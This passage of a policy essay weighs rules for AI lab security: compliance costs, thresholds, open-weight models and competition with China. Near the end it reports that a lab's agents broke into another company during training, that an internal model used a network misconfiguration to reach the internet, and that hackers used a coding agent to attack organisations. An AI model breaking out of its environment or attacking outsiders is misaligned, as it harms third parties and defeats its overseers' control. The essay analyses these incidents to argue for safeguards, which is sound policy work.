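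Small, efficient labs are harder to deal with. A government could keep the power to designate such a lab individually if tests showed that its model was dangerous. It would then use capability both to bring in the occasional small lab and to decide how much security each covered lab needs. Large labs could not escape the rules by avoiding tests, because they would already be covered based on their spending, and the rules could require testing.

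### Whether rules protect the largest labs

Rules can protect big companies from competition because much of the cost of complying is the same for firms of any size. The Pentagon expects a Level 2 certificate to cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years and a larger firm $118,000. The yearly cost is about 0.7% of revenue for a small firm with $5 million in revenue, and less than 0.01% for a larger one with $500 million.

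GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024) puts the total cost of CMMC at $4.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year and reports that the Pentagon concluded the program would significantly affect many small firms. Under the old FedRAMP process, a provider usually needed a federal agency to sponsor it, which was a further barrier. The 20x route drops this requirement to help young companies, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

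The reply is that a high threshold exempts small firms, and that building one of the most capable models already costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies doing so. Security rules would add little to the cost of building such a model, and a regulator with so few companies to watch could give each one more attention.

This reply is mostly right, but rules can still affect small firms that they don't formally cover. CMMC makes large contractors pass its requirements on to their subcontractors, and JD Supra reports that several large contractors demanded compliance before the rules required it. A lab would probably pass its own requirements on to the small companies that test its models. That would have been useful in 2026, when a contractor's mistake led to several breaches, but the smallest contractors might leave the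 market. A threshold also penalises growth. A lab that spends $990 million a year might postpone a project to stay below $1 billion, so new duties should take effect gradually.

### Open-weight developers

A rule requiring all developers to keep their weights secret would effectively ban open weights, and researchers, small companies and people defending themselves against hackers would lose the benefits. If the rule exempts open-weight developers, closed labs can complain that they pay to guard something a competitor gives away.

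The fairness of the closed labs' complaint depends on how close open models are to closed ones in capability. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with the best closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results. When asked to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 never took full control in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

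The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the comparison suggests that a thief would have gained a lot by stealing their weights in July. But the gap was narrowing, and Kimi K3 could already break into a weakly defended network by itself. A closed lab would have a good case for relaxing its protection of a model once an equally capable one was freely available.

A sensible rule would require secrecy only for weights that a developer has chosen not to publish. An open-weight developer would still have to protect a model before its release, prevent tampering with the official copy, and stop its models from attacking outsiders during tests. Whether a developer should be allowed to publish a particular model is a separate question, and security rules are a bad way to settle it.

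### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. Rules that bind every American lab would keep careful labs from losing to careless American competitors, but they would not bind Chinese labs.

Security also protects a lead. Suppose an American lab is eight months ahead of its Chinese competitors, and stronger security slows its research by 10%. After a year, its lead will have shrunk by about 1.2 months. If a spy steals its best model, the lab may lose all eight months. Security that cuts the yearly probability of theft by more than 15 percentage points would therefore save more of the lead, on average, than the slowdown loses. If security slowed research by only 2%, a cut of more than three points would be enough.

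The numbers are invented, and they probably exaggerate the damage from one theft, because a thief who copies a model does not get the skills of the people who built it. But they suggest that the same concern about China can justify cheap protections for the weights and count against expensive ones that achieve little. Protecting weights also does not prevent attackers from misusing a model they have not stolen. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations.

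Unpredictable rules may do more harm to American labs than strict ones. When the US government's order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries use open-weight models as one form of insurance, and Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. A foreign bank might accept an American model with strict security rules but avoid one it could suddenly lose.

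### What weak security cost in 2026

Weak security also slowed the labs down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The pause affected the training that prepared its latest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September another internal model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

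Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses also delayed safety work, because labs use hacking evaluations to learn what their models can do.

Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so security measures that slowed the affected training by 4% would delay it about as much as one such pause every year. Measures that slowed it by 1% would be worth having if they prevented one pause every four years, even ignoring the harm to outsiders. This is only a rough guide, because other research continued during the pauses and nobody can be sure which measures would have prevented them.

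The labs paused voluntarily, which is to their credit, but this is weak evidence that no law was necessary. OpenAI's first pause came only after its agents had broken into another company, and neither lab had to stay paused until an outsider was satisfied. A lab with less money or a closer rival might have carried on.

Some of the missing protections were also cheap compared with SL5. OpenAI has since described cutting off live internet access during training, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to test them. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, calls much of this "basic hygiene". He thinks rules on training security are the least controversial of the proposals he reviewed, and would also support requiring labs to monitor their agents and report serious incidents.
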